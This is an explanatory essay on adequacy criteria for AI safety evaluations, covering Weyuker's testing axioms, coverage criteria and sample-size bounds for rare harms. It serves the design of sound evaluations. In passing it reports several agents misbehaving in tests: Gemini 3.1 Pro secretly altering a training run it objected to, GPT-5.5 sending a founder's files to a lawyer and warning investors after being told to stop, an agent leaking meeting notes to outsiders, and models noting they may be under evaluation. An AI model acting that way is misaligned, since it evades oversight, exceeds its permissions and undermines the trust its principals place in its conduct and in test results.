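# What properties should an adequacy criterion for AI safety evaluations satisfy?

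## What an adequacy criterion is, and what it judges in an AI system

An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding whether a system has had enough testing. The term comes from software engineering. Almost every program accepts more inputs than anyone could try, so a tester runs the program on chosen inputs, checks the outputs, and has to stop somewhere. An adequacy criterion sets the stopping point in advance, in terms that someone else can check. Two examples are "run every line of the program at least once" and "try every combination of settings".

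People who test AI systems face the same decision and mostly settle it case by case. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that no widely accepted adequacy standard exists for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by using software tools. Practitioners go by edge cases, samples of recorded runs or a failure rate they consider tolerable. Testing of ordinary software was once in much the same state. *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) repeated an older complaint that testers usually stopped when the scheduled time ran out, or when all their tests ran without an error. A tester can satisfy either rule with a handful of easy tests.

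### The definition

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, defines an adequacy criterion as a function C that takes a program P, a specification S (the statement of what the program should do) and a test set T, and returns true or false. If C(P, S, T) is true, then T is adequate for testing P against S. The survey also defines a graded version, which returns a number between 0 and 1. Choosing a threshold r turns a graded measure M into a yes-or-no rule that accepts T whenever M(P, S, T) is at least r.

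Most criteria used in practice score a test set by counting. Pezzè and Young (2007), in *Test Case Selection and Adequacy Criteria*, treat a criterion as a list of test obligations, each of which at least one test must meet. Coverage is the fraction of obligations met, so a test set that meets 85 of 100 has a coverage of 0.85. They liken such criteria to building codes. A buyer may well reject a house that violates the code, but nobody buys a house only because it complies. Similarly, a criterion is more useful for identifying poor test sets than for confirming that a test set is good.

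A five-line program can show how this works. It decides whether a message may be sent. Messages to colleagues are always allowed, and messages to outsiders need approval.

```
1  input recipient, approved
2  send := yes
3  if recipient is outside the company then
4      send := approved
5  output send
```

At line 3 the program has two branches: it either runs line 4 or skips it. Weyuker calls a test set "branch adequate" if its tests together take every branch. A single test with an approved message to an outsider runs all five lines but takes only one of the two branches, so branch coverage is 0.5. Adding a test with a message to a colleague covers the other branch and raises coverage to 1.

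Now suppose the programmer mistyped line 4 as `send := yes`. Both tests still pass, since both messages were supposed to go out. The test set is branch adequate, but it doesn't reveal that the program now sends every unapproved message addressed to an outsider. If the tester had happened to pick an unapproved message for the outside recipient, the test set would still have been branch adequate, and it would have caught the fault.

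### Verdicts, scores and ways of choosing tests

The mistyped program shows why adequacy and verdict are different judgements. The verdict is whether the system passed its tests, while adequacy is whether there were enough tests. Zhu and colleagues point out that measuring adequacy does not depend on the results of checking the outputs, whether the criterion is based on the program or the specification. However, the textbook chapter that goes with Pezzè and Young's slides, *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* (2007), counts a criterion as satisfied only if all the tests also succeed. Weyuker considered that requirement and left it out because it conflicts with her axiom that extra tests cannot make testing inadequate. Her usage is better for safety work, where an evaluator may need to state that the testing was thorough and that the system failed.

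A benchmark score summarizes verdicts, and it can be high even when large parts of a specification go untested. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) measured this for "skills", written instructions that people load into an agent to teach it a procedure. The study broke each skill into conditional rules, such as a rule that the agent shall use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. A recorded run covered a rule only if the rule's condition came up, and only then could the run pass or fail it. Loading the skill or talking about the instruction did not count. Across five combinations of agent and model on the leaderboard of a benchmark named SkillsBench, the runs covered on average between 38.66% and 45.51% of the rules. A language model did the labelling and agreed with human labels on whether a rule was covered in 88.58% of sampled cases, so the exact percentages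 are uncertain, but errors at that rate would not explain why more than half of the rules were uncovered.

An adequacy criterion differs subtly from a method for choosing tests. Zhu and colleagues describe selection rules as generators, which produce adequate test sets, and adequacy criteria as acceptors, which judge a finished test set. The two are mathematically interchangeable if the generator defines the whole class of adequate test sets. Much AI testing doesn't define such a class. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful behaviour in AI agents by inventing workplace scenarios, simulating them, reading the transcripts and reworking the scenarios that looked promising. In 11 of 20 attempts at one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered a training run that it objected to. This is a good way to find failures, but the researchers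 warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version of the scenario that would trigger the behaviour. They had no rule for deciding when a search that finds nothing has gone on long enough, which an adequacy criterion would supply.

### From ideal tests to axioms

The first attempt at a theory aimed much higher than "enough". Edsger Dijkstra had argued in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Goodenough and Gerhart answered, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), with a theorem that properly structured tests can show exactly that. The theorem rests on two properties of a criterion, which Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, later wrote out as formulas. In words:

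- A criterion is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it agree: either the program passes every one of them or it passes none.
- A criterion is valid if, whenever the program mishandles some input, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion fails.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing any one adequate test set proves that a program is correct. Suppose the program mishandles some input. By validity, it fails some adequate test set. By reliability, all adequate test sets give the same result, so it fails them all.

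On the mistyped program, branch coverage is valid, since one adequate test set catches the fault, but not reliable, since another misses it. The criterion "test only messages to colleagues" is reliable because all of its test sets pass, but it is not valid because none of them can find the fault. Weyuker and Ostrand showed in 1980 that for any given program, a criterion has at least one of the two properties. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that no adequate test set catches. All adequate test sets then pass, so they agree, and the criterion is reliable.

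According to Zhu and colleagues, Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid. The example suggests why. If line 4 is typed correctly, every test set passes, and branch coverage is trivially reliable and valid. If line 4 is mistyped, branch coverage is valid but not reliable. The tester would therefore have to know whether the program was correct to know whether the criterion was both.

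Weyuker's response was to give up the link to correctness. The purpose of testing, she wrote, is to uncover errors, and the purpose of a criterion is to assess how well someone has done the testing. She then asked which properties any sensible criterion should have, and proposed eight axioms:

1. Applicability: every program has an adequate test set.
2. Non-exhaustive applicability: some program has an adequate test set that leaves out part of the specification's domain.
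3. Monotonicity: if T is adequate for P, then so is every test set that contains T.
4. Inadequate empty set: the empty set is not adequate for any program.
5. Antiextensionality: there are programs P and Q with the same input-output behaviour, and a test set that is adequate for P but not for Q.
6. General multiple change: there are programs P and Q that differ only in their constants and in their relational and arithmetic operators, and a test set that is adequate for P but not for Q.
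7. Antidecomposition: there is a program P with a component Q, and a test set adequate for P, such that the values reaching Q during those tests are not adequate for Q.
8. Anticomposition: there are programs P and Q, and a test set T, such that T is adequate for P and the outputs of P on T are adequate for Q, but T is not adequate for P followed by Q.

Weyuker wrote these for program-based criteria, such as branch coverage, which measure how thoroughly a test set exercises the program's own structure. A specification-based criterion measures whether the tests exercise each of the features identified in the specification. Zhu and colleagues add criteria that combine both sources, and interface-based criteria, which use only the type and range of the inputs. Weyuker chose program-based criteria partly because most proposed criteria were of that kind and partly because they are easier to automate.

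### The same terms for an AI system

| Term | Ordinary program | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| P | the source code | the model's weights, with its prompt, tools and sampling settings |
| S | the required output for each input | a safety claim |
| T | a set of inputs | a set of scenarios, each run one or more times |
| Grader | a comparison with the expected output | a person, a program or another model that labels each run |

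The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and the sampling settings control how much chance enters its choice of words. P has to include more than the weights because people deploy more than the weights. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with its harness, the software that lets it call tools. A new system prompt therefore makes a new P, even if the model is unchanged.

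The specification also differs from Weyuker's S, which gives one correct output for each input. A safety claim such as "the agent does not send data outside the company without permission" only rules out some conduct, so thousands of different replies to the same request may all be acceptable.

The test set T must include the number of runs as well as the scenarios, because the same scenario can end differently each time. In Weyuker's setting, by contrast, a second run of the same test would be wasted effort. Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial, and calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials succeeds in three in a row only about 42% of the time.

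The grader determines which runs count as failures. Anthropic lists code, models and humans as types of grader, and it distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The function C does not take the grader as an input, so a test set can satisfy a criterion even if its grader is wrong half the time.

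Program-based criteria apply only in part to AI systems. The harness is ordinary code with branches that developers could cover, but they mostly do not. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) found limited coverage in most of the ten agent projects examined, and in eight of them the code that depends on the language model had lower line coverage than the project as a whole. The model itself is harder to cover because, according to *Autonomous Systems*, a page by the US standards institute NIST, a neural network's behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of data, not on written decisions that a test could take one way or the other. Researchers have tried neuron coverage, a count of the network's units that the tests activate, but NIST finds it far from clear that this has much to do with safety. NIST suggests that covering combinations of input conditions may be the only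 way to judge adequacy for such systems. Similarly, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes recent literature on agents as treating adequacy less as coverage of all possible actions than as evidence that the tests exercised the declared workflow, the rules on tool access and the restrictions.

Tests also come in two kinds. A behavioural test uses only the system's inputs, outputs and actions. An internals-based test also reads the weights, or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input. A model's written reasoning counts as behaviour, since it is text the model outputs. Lynch and colleagues read such reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what led the model to act.

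### Whether expected use belongs in the criterion

C has three arguments, and Weyuker considered a fourth: how people will use the program. She imagined a text formatter that arrives for testing with a note that only secretaries will use it, for letters and reports, and the same formatter with a note that only Pascal programmers will use it, to lay out their code. She thought the two should not need different tests, because testers certify the program, and a manager may later hand the "adequately tested" formatter to the other group. Features that nobody was going to use, she observed, "have a way of becoming used". If testers did cover only one environment, she wanted that fact added to the specification, so that users would know to treat other uses as untested.

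Part of this argument applies even more strongly to a general-purpose model than to the formatter. The same model may help a pupil with homework and process loans at a bank, and the developer cannot list next year's uses. But Weyuker also assumed that testers could reach every part of the specification, which is plausible for a formatter with a list of features but not for a general-purpose model. Such a model accepts any text, and a claim that it never gives dangerous help covers all of that text. Testers therefore have to sample, and any sample puts more weight on some uses than on others.

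Anthropic's advice directly contradicts Weyuker's. Anthropic advises developers to turn reports from the bug tracker and support queue into tests, so that the suite reflects actual usage, and to prioritize the failures with the most impact on users. This makes sense for product quality but is weaker guidance for safety, because a feature that few people use can do the most damage, and an attacker will not use the system the way past customers did.

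Her remedy of writing the conditions of use into S holds up best. A company that deploys an agent with three tools can restrict its safety claim to those three, and the claim lapses when someone connects a fourth. A developer that releases a model to the public has no such limit to set. It can make a broad claim that its tests barely cover or a narrow one that leaves many users without assurance. Either way, the assumption about use is in the specification, where others can see it and object.

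### An office agent and three criteria

One example is an agent that does office work for a company and has access to its files. The specification is the claim already quoted, that the agent must not send data outside the company without permission.

Failures of this sort turn up readily in simulations. In one task in *ClawsBench* (2026), which places agents in simulated workspaces, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite complied with all three requests to pass meeting notes to outsiders. The notes included a $1.2 million budget approval and hiring plans. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that starts with a legitimate request to summarise a sales report. A user then claims to have a manager's approval and asks the assistant to send the data to an external recipient. They base the result on the actions the agent executed and the policy and permissions in force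 at that moment. Testers can run such tests without real leaks. The simulated company in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has a gateway that records every change the agent attempts and blocks it from taking effect.

Three settings define the scenarios for the office agent. The first is the tool, which is email, a file share or a web form. The second is whether there is a goal conflict, meaning that the agent has some reason to break the rule. Lynch and colleagues observed such a conflict when OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working on a founder's laptop, found signs that he was misleading his investors. It passed facts from his files to a lawyer and later warned the investors, after he had told it to stop. The third setting is whether the scenario looks like a test or like real work. In 12 of the 20 runs of the training-run scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might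 be in an evaluation.

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 scenario types. We can define three criteria for covering them. The tool criterion requires one test for each tool, so three tests can satisfy it. The pair criterion requires every pair of settings to occur together in some test. The full criterion requires a test of each of the twelve types.

The pair criterion comes from combinatorial testing, where engineers use a "covering array", a small set of tests that contains every combination of values for any two factors, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains for disturbances to the inputs of deep learning systems. The office agent has 16 such pairs: six of tool and conflict, six of tool and appearance, and four of conflict and appearance. Six tests suffice, and no fewer could, because each test contains only one of the six pairs of tool and conflict. The following set works:

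| Tool | Conflict, looks like a test | Conflict, looks real | No conflict, looks like a test | No conflict, looks real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | run | – | – | run |
| File share | – | run | run | – |
| Web form | – | run | run | – |

The three criteria, used as graded measures, give the same test sets very different scores. The smallest set here includes one test of each tool, always without a conflict and always in a scenario that looks like a test.

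| Test set | Tool criterion | Pair criterion | Full criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three easy tests | 3 of 3 | 7 of 16 | 3 of 12 |
| The six tests above | 3 of 3 | 16 of 16 | 6 of 12 |
| All twelve types | 3 of 3 | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

Any test set that satisfies the full criterion also satisfies the pair criterion, and any that satisfies the pair criterion also satisfies the tool criterion. Software researchers say the stronger criterion subsumes the weaker one.

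None of the six tests combines email with a conflict in a scenario that looks real, so an agent that leaks only under those conditions passes all six. Each tool gets two tests, which must differ in both conflict and appearance. If one of each tool's tests had a conflict and looked real, the other would have no conflict and look like a test, so the set would never include a conflict in a scenario that looks like a test. Every six-test set therefore leaves at least one tool untested in the situation that matters most, a conflict in a scenario that looks real.

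Whether that is acceptable depends on how many settings it takes to produce a failure. Combinatorial testing assumes that a few usually suffice. NIST says that all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors, which is an argument for covering more than pairs. It cites a fatal self-driving car crash that took four: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. For the office agent, the pair criterion assumes that no leak needs all three settings at once. That assumption looks weak for an agent that breaks the rule only when it has a motive and believes the work is real, because those are already two conditions, and any weakness specific to one tool adds a third.

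Even meeting the full criterion falls far short of exhaustive testing, because each of the twelve types stands for an unlimited number of concrete scenarios, with different files, names and wording. On the approach of Tan and colleagues, the email type would count as covered only if a run reaches the point at which the rule applies. If the mail tool crashes before the agent can decide whether to send anything, the test plan entry is complete, but the evaluator has no evidence about how the agent handles email. Asif and colleagues label such runs "indeterminate" and keep them separate from both safe and unsafe results.

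## Whether the criterion can be met: applicability, sample size and rare harms

Applicability, the first of the eight axioms, requires every program to have an adequate test set. Weyuker ranked it as the most important property because, without it, a tester whose tests fall short may be unable to tell whether the tests are poor or the program cannot be adequately tested. Suppose the tests cover 80% of a program's branches. The tester should continue if better tests would reach the other 20%, but not if those branches are dead code, which no input can reach. No algorithm can determine which is the case for every program.

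### Criteria that some programs can never satisfy

Path coverage requires a test for every route through the program. It breaks the axiom in a program of four lines, adapted from Weyuker:

```
1  input x
2  if x ≤ 0 then x := –x else x := 1 – x
3  if x = –1 then x := 1 else x := x + 1
4  output x
```

Lines 2 and 3 each branch two ways, which makes four paths. No input takes the "then" branch of both lines, because line 2 turns any number up to 0 into one that is 0 or more, so x can't be –1 when line 3 checks it. Tests can therefore cover only three of the four paths, even if the tester runs every integer. Changing the 0 in line 2 to a 1 leaves every output the same but makes all four paths reachable, and the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 then cover them.

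Unreachable paths are common in real code. Zhu and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which Weyuker applied a criterion that follows each variable from where it gets a value to where the program uses it. On average, 49% of the paths in one group of programs and 56% in another could never run. The usual fix is to count only the elements that can run, which gives a "feasible version" of the criterion. Every program then has an adequate test set, but the tester may be unable to decide whether a given test set is adequate. This fix doesn't work for path coverage, since a program with a loop can have infinitely many paths.

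Weyuker assumed that a computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so any adequate test set is finite. Zhu and Hall dropped this assumption in 1993 and replaced the axiom with finite applicability: for every program and every score r below 1, some finite test set has an adequacy of at least r. They derived it from two simpler properties. The first is that the exhaustive test set, which contains every input, scores 1. The second, convergence, is that the scores of a growing series of test sets approach the score of all of them combined. If a tester adds inputs one by one, in an order that eventually reaches all of them, the scores must therefore approach 1 and reach r after finitely many tests. The argument fails when a program contains dead code, because even the exhaustive set then scores less than 1. It also fails for all-or-nothing path coverage of programs with loops, because that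 criterion rejects every finite set and so violates convergence.

Two further axioms rule out trivial criteria. Non-exhaustive applicability rules out any criterion that always requires testing every input. Weyuker accepted that a program with only one possible input needs exhaustive testing, because the only alternative is no testing, but a test set is normally supposed to represent inputs that nobody ran. The inadequate empty set axiom rules out any criterion that can be met without running the program. Weyuker held to this even for programs proved correct, because experience had shown that such programs often still had errors.

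Both axioms apply to AI systems, with one addition to the second. Runs that never reach the decision being tested, such as those in which the office agent's mail tool crashes first, should not count towards adequacy, because even a hundred of them are effectively an empty test set.

### One run per input is not enough

Applicability holds in principle for language models too. A model reads and writes tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and its input has a maximum length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. But there are far too many to test them all. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, point out that even the replies to a single prompt cannot feasibly be enumerated, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows on the order of V^L replies of length L. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example,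 allows 10^500 replies of 100 tokens.

Skill rules can also be unreachable, like dead code. The rules left uncovered in the study by Tan and colleagues may need different tasks, or they may have conditions that no task in that environment can bring about. The tester cannot tell which from a coverage score, as with Weyuker's 80%.

Randomness in the model's output adds a difficulty that the axioms do not account for. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different labels (refused, partly answered or answered) in different runs. Some labels changed even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Larsen attributes this to small differences in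 hardware arithmetic and to inconsistent grading.

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority of the 20 runs 92.5% of the time. This agreement rate makes single runs look better than they are for safety work, because if a model refuses a request 19 times and answers it once, the majority label is "refused" and a single run will usually agree.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models to look for rare harmful replies. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. After 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74% had produced at least one. With that many samples, the grader's mistakes also matter, since a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 replies would flag 63% of the requests. However,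 the same grader flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so a false-alarm rate common to both models would not explain most of Llama's 74%.

### Applicability within a budget

Weyuker suggested that the axiom might require a "reasonably sized" adequate test set, and left this as an open problem. AI evaluation needs a solution, because an adequate test set is no help if it is too large to run. A workable version of the requirement is *applicability within a budget*, a term coined here. A criterion has this property for a system P, a specification S and a budget of N runs if some test set of at most N runs is adequate for testing P against S.

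The full criterion for the office agent can be met with twelve or more runs, because one test of each scenario type satisfies it. But twelve clean runs are weak evidence about how often the agent leaks. An agent that leaks in one run out of five would complete twelve independent runs without a leak 7% of the time, and one that leaks in one run out of a hundred would do so 89% of the time. A claim about leak rates therefore needs a criterion that counts runs as well as scenario types.

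Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many runs are needed to detect rare harms in red-team evaluations, where people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a system fails in a fraction p of independent runs, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 – p)^n, which Kaur calls the probability of false certification. Keeping this probability below 5% takes 299 runs if the harm rate is 1%, and 29,956 if the rate is 0.01%.

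The same expression gives an upper bound on the harm rate when a test finds no failures. Setting (1 – p)^520 equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 0.57%, so 0 failures in 520 runs rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. The rule of three, which two medical statisticians published in 1983, is a shortcut that puts the bound at about 3/n after n trials without a failure, or 0.58% for 520 trials.

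### How far a clean result should change a belief

A bound doesn't settle how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the worse one, the system's harm rate is p. Under the acceptable one it is rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the worse hypothesis divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

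Λ = [(1 – p) / (1 – rp)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of the worse hypothesis by Λ gives the odds after the test. With 520 prompts, a harm rate of 0.1% and r = 0.5, Λ is 0.77, so someone who began at even odds would still give the worse hypothesis a 44% probability. At a harm rate of 1%, Λ is 0.07 and that probability drops to 7%. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because a rare harm would probably not have shown up anyway.

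If an evaluator wants Λ to be no higher than a threshold τ, the number of runs follows:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 – p) / (1 – rp)] ≈ –ln τ / (p(1 – r))

Fixing the largest affordable number of runs, N_max, and solving for the harm rate gives the boundary

p_min ≈ –ln τ / (N_max(1 – r)).

Kaur's two theorems show that for harm rates above p_min, some number of clean runs within the budget is strong enough evidence, but for rates below it, no number within the budget is, however varied the prompts. With a budget of 100,000 runs and a requirement only to halve the odds, p_min is about 1 in 72,000.

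The threshold τ depends on L, the loss from deploying an unsafe system divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Deployment has the lower expected loss when the odds of the worse hypothesis after the test are at most 1/L. Those odds equal the prior odds O₀ times Λ, so the requirement is Λ ≤ τ, where τ = 1/(L·O₀). A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs τ = 0.01. The table gives the number of clean runs needed for this and two weaker standards, with r = 0.5 for the changes in odds.

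| Standard | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A more suspicious regulator, who starts at odds of ten to one against the system, needs τ = 0.001 and 1,372 runs at a harm rate of 1%, compared with 915 runs for the first regulator. The two regulators can therefore agree about the tests and still disagree about adequacy. The function C from the definition does not take costs or prior odds as inputs, so evaluators who use this criterion have to publish both along with the specification.

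Kaur calculates that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm, but her formula shows that both results favour the acceptable hypothesis. The worse hypothesis predicts about five harms in 520 prompts and the acceptable one predicts between two and three, so seeing only one is closer to what the acceptable hypothesis predicts. However, if the specification is that the agent never sends data out without permission, one confirmed leak shows that the agent violates it, whatever the odds.

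Kaur then compared these requirements with the sizes of eight published test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to keep false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough at 0.1%. The suites are less adequate for comparing models. At a harm rate of 1%, their chance of detecting that a new model has halved the rate ranges from 14.9% to 59.3%, and an 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts per model. Kaur acknowledges that these calculations consider only size. The smallest suite, XSTest, consists of harmless requests and measures whether models refuse too much, so a perfect score would not be evidence about harm, however many items the suite had.

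### Better tests instead of more tests

The value of p depends on both the system and how the tester looks for failures. Kaur therefore replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that a testing procedure provokes a failure if the system is unsafe, and q₀, the chance that it does so if the system is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials becomes [(1 – q₁) / (1 – q₀)]^n.

| q₁ | q₀ | Λ after one clean trial | Λ after five |
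|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

All three procedures break unsafe systems 90% of the time. One clean trial of the first provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list at a harm rate of 0.1%, while clean trials of the last provide none, however many are run. An attack success rate, the figure that red teams usually report, cannot distinguish between the procedures because it leaves out q₀, the rate at which a procedure breaks acceptable models. Kaur chose the rates in these examples to show the pattern and did not measure them. Measuring q₁ requires a reference model with a known fault. Measuring q₀ is harder because someone must first establish that the reference model is acceptable.

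The calculation also depends on what counts as one trial. An expert who tries a hundred approaches on the office agent, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires another expert or another random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. Counting every message as a trial would make n a hundred times too large.

Prompts from a fixed list can overlap too. If testers write 25 variants of each of 12 office scenarios, the 300 runs provide less information than 300 independent ones, because an agent that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs, n, by 1 + (m – 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the 300 runs count as about 88. Kaur treats this as an approximation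 and recommends modelling the dependence to get formal bounds.

Published results often omit the information a reader needs to make the correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The developers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

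### Testing the assumptions

The evaluator can set p to the harm rate they want to rule out, which the specification can supply, so they don't need to know the system's true rate before testing it. Angell and colleagues note that a service with a million queries a day and a harm rate of one in a million produces one harmful output a day on average. To rule out a higher rate, a developer needs about three million runs without a harmful output, by the rule of three. The harm rate also depends on the grader, because a grader that flags borderline replies finds more failures in the same system.

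Independence is easier to defend if testers draw their scenarios at random from the tasks that the system will face. Each draw then has the same overall chance of a failure, even if the tasks differ enormously in difficulty. This does not hold for repeated runs of a few scenarios. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. For Llama 3.1 8B, one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated harm probability of about one in eight million, but the worst of 25 rewordings had a probability of 0.28. Thousands of clean runs of the original wording would not have revealed the risk from that rewording. A model that recognises tests is a worse problem, because what *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls a "naïve safety case" assumes a fixed chance of failure, and such a model breaks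 that assumption.

Kaur's boundary could also move if testers found rare failures without waiting for them to occur by chance. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They alter a model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, sample replies from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. The weighted average estimates the original model's harm rate. These estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

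A 10- to 20-fold saving would lower p_min by the same factor, which is useful, but the boundary would remain. Kaur specified that a method would overturn her result if its testing effort grew more slowly than 1/p as harms became rarer, and a saving of this size does not show that. The method also needs access to the weights, and the tests covered single replies from small models to fixed lists of requests. A low estimate is also no reassurance if the altered model never produces some kind of failure that the original can.

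Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible replies to a prompt for harmful ones and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. The sum can never exceed the true harm probability, so it gives a lower bound that holds with certainty. The method can therefore prove that a system exceeds its permitted harm rate on a given prompt, but not that the system stays below that rate.

### When the tests do not resemble use

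These bounds apply only to the distribution from which the tests were drawn. If a failure is confined to situations that make up almost none of the tests but almost all of the use, a clean result places no limit on the harm rate in use. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. This shows only that the prompts differ from ordinary use. They may still be close to what attackers write, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

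Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates the problem with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, while a tester with 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results by the real proportions. Wiesbrock concludes that a rule for ending tests of a machine-learning system needs representative test cases, and that combinatorial testing gives invalid results without weighting by real proportions.

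Representative tests are right for estimating rates but poor for finding rare failures. Suppose the office agent meets a goal conflict in one real task out of a thousand, leaks in 10% of those tasks, and never leaks otherwise. A representative sample of 520 tasks would show no leak 95% of the time. Sixty runs, five for each of the twelve scenario types, would include 30 with a conflict and would show at least one leak 96% of the time. The raw leak rate in those 60 runs would average 5%, which is 500 times the real rate, but weighting the results by how often conflicts occur in real tasks corrects it to 0.01%.

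Severity matters as well as frequency. Zhu and colleagues report a 1993 result by Tsoukalas and others, who divided a program's inputs into classes and asked how sure testers could be about the expected cost of failures. Assuming the tests find no failure, the best plan is to give each class a number of tests proportional to its frequency multiplied by the cost of a failure there. A class that comes up once in a thousand tasks, but where a failure costs a thousand times as much, gets about as many tests as all the routine work together. This partly answers Weyuker's objection to including expected use in a criterion, since a rarely used feature still gets thorough testing if its failure could do serious damage. The method does not help when nobody knows the frequencies or the costs.

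OpenAI has tried to obtain the frequencies directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They argue that coverage then depends on sample size and on how well the graders spot misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, so a large developer can go well beyond Kaur's example budget of 100,000 runs, at least for single replies.

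The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a misbehaviour called calculator hacking when the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded, so more conversations would not have reduced them. A developer who relies on a statistical bound from such a simulation should add a margin for errors of this size. The main analysis left out business customers, conversations with attached files and the coding product Codex, so it provides little evidence about systems like the office agent.

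### Is a criterion that nobody can meet defective?

Weyuker objected to unmeetable criteria because the tester can't tell why a test set has fallen short. A sample-size criterion avoids that problem. If the claim about the office agent requires 29,956 clean runs and the company can pay for only 5,000, the company knows before the first run that its budget is too small. It also knows that 5,000 clean runs would support a weaker claim, a leak rate below about 0.06% by the rule of three. Because such a criterion is informative even when it can't be met, applicability could be weakened for AI systems to require that either an adequate test set exists within the budget or evaluators can establish in advance that none does.

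This only works if someone sets the harm rate and the threshold before looking at the budget. An evaluator with a budget of 2,000 runs who then picks a harm rate that 2,000 runs can rule out will always pass. Kaur recommends that laboratories register their target rates and decision rules in advance, which would at least make such adjustments visible.

For harms below p_min, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. She names findings about a model's internals, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and structured expert judgement. But nobody has done the same calculation for these alternatives, and Kaur leaves their limits as open work. Evaluators know that the benchmark evidence is weak, but if they switch, they won't know whether the new evidence is any stronger. Sometimes a developer can change the system instead. If the office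 agent's mail tool rejects every address outside the company, the claim that the agent never emails outsiders depends on a few lines of ordinary code, and any developer can achieve branch coverage of those lines.

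## Whether more testing can make testing inadequate: monotonicity and diminishing returns

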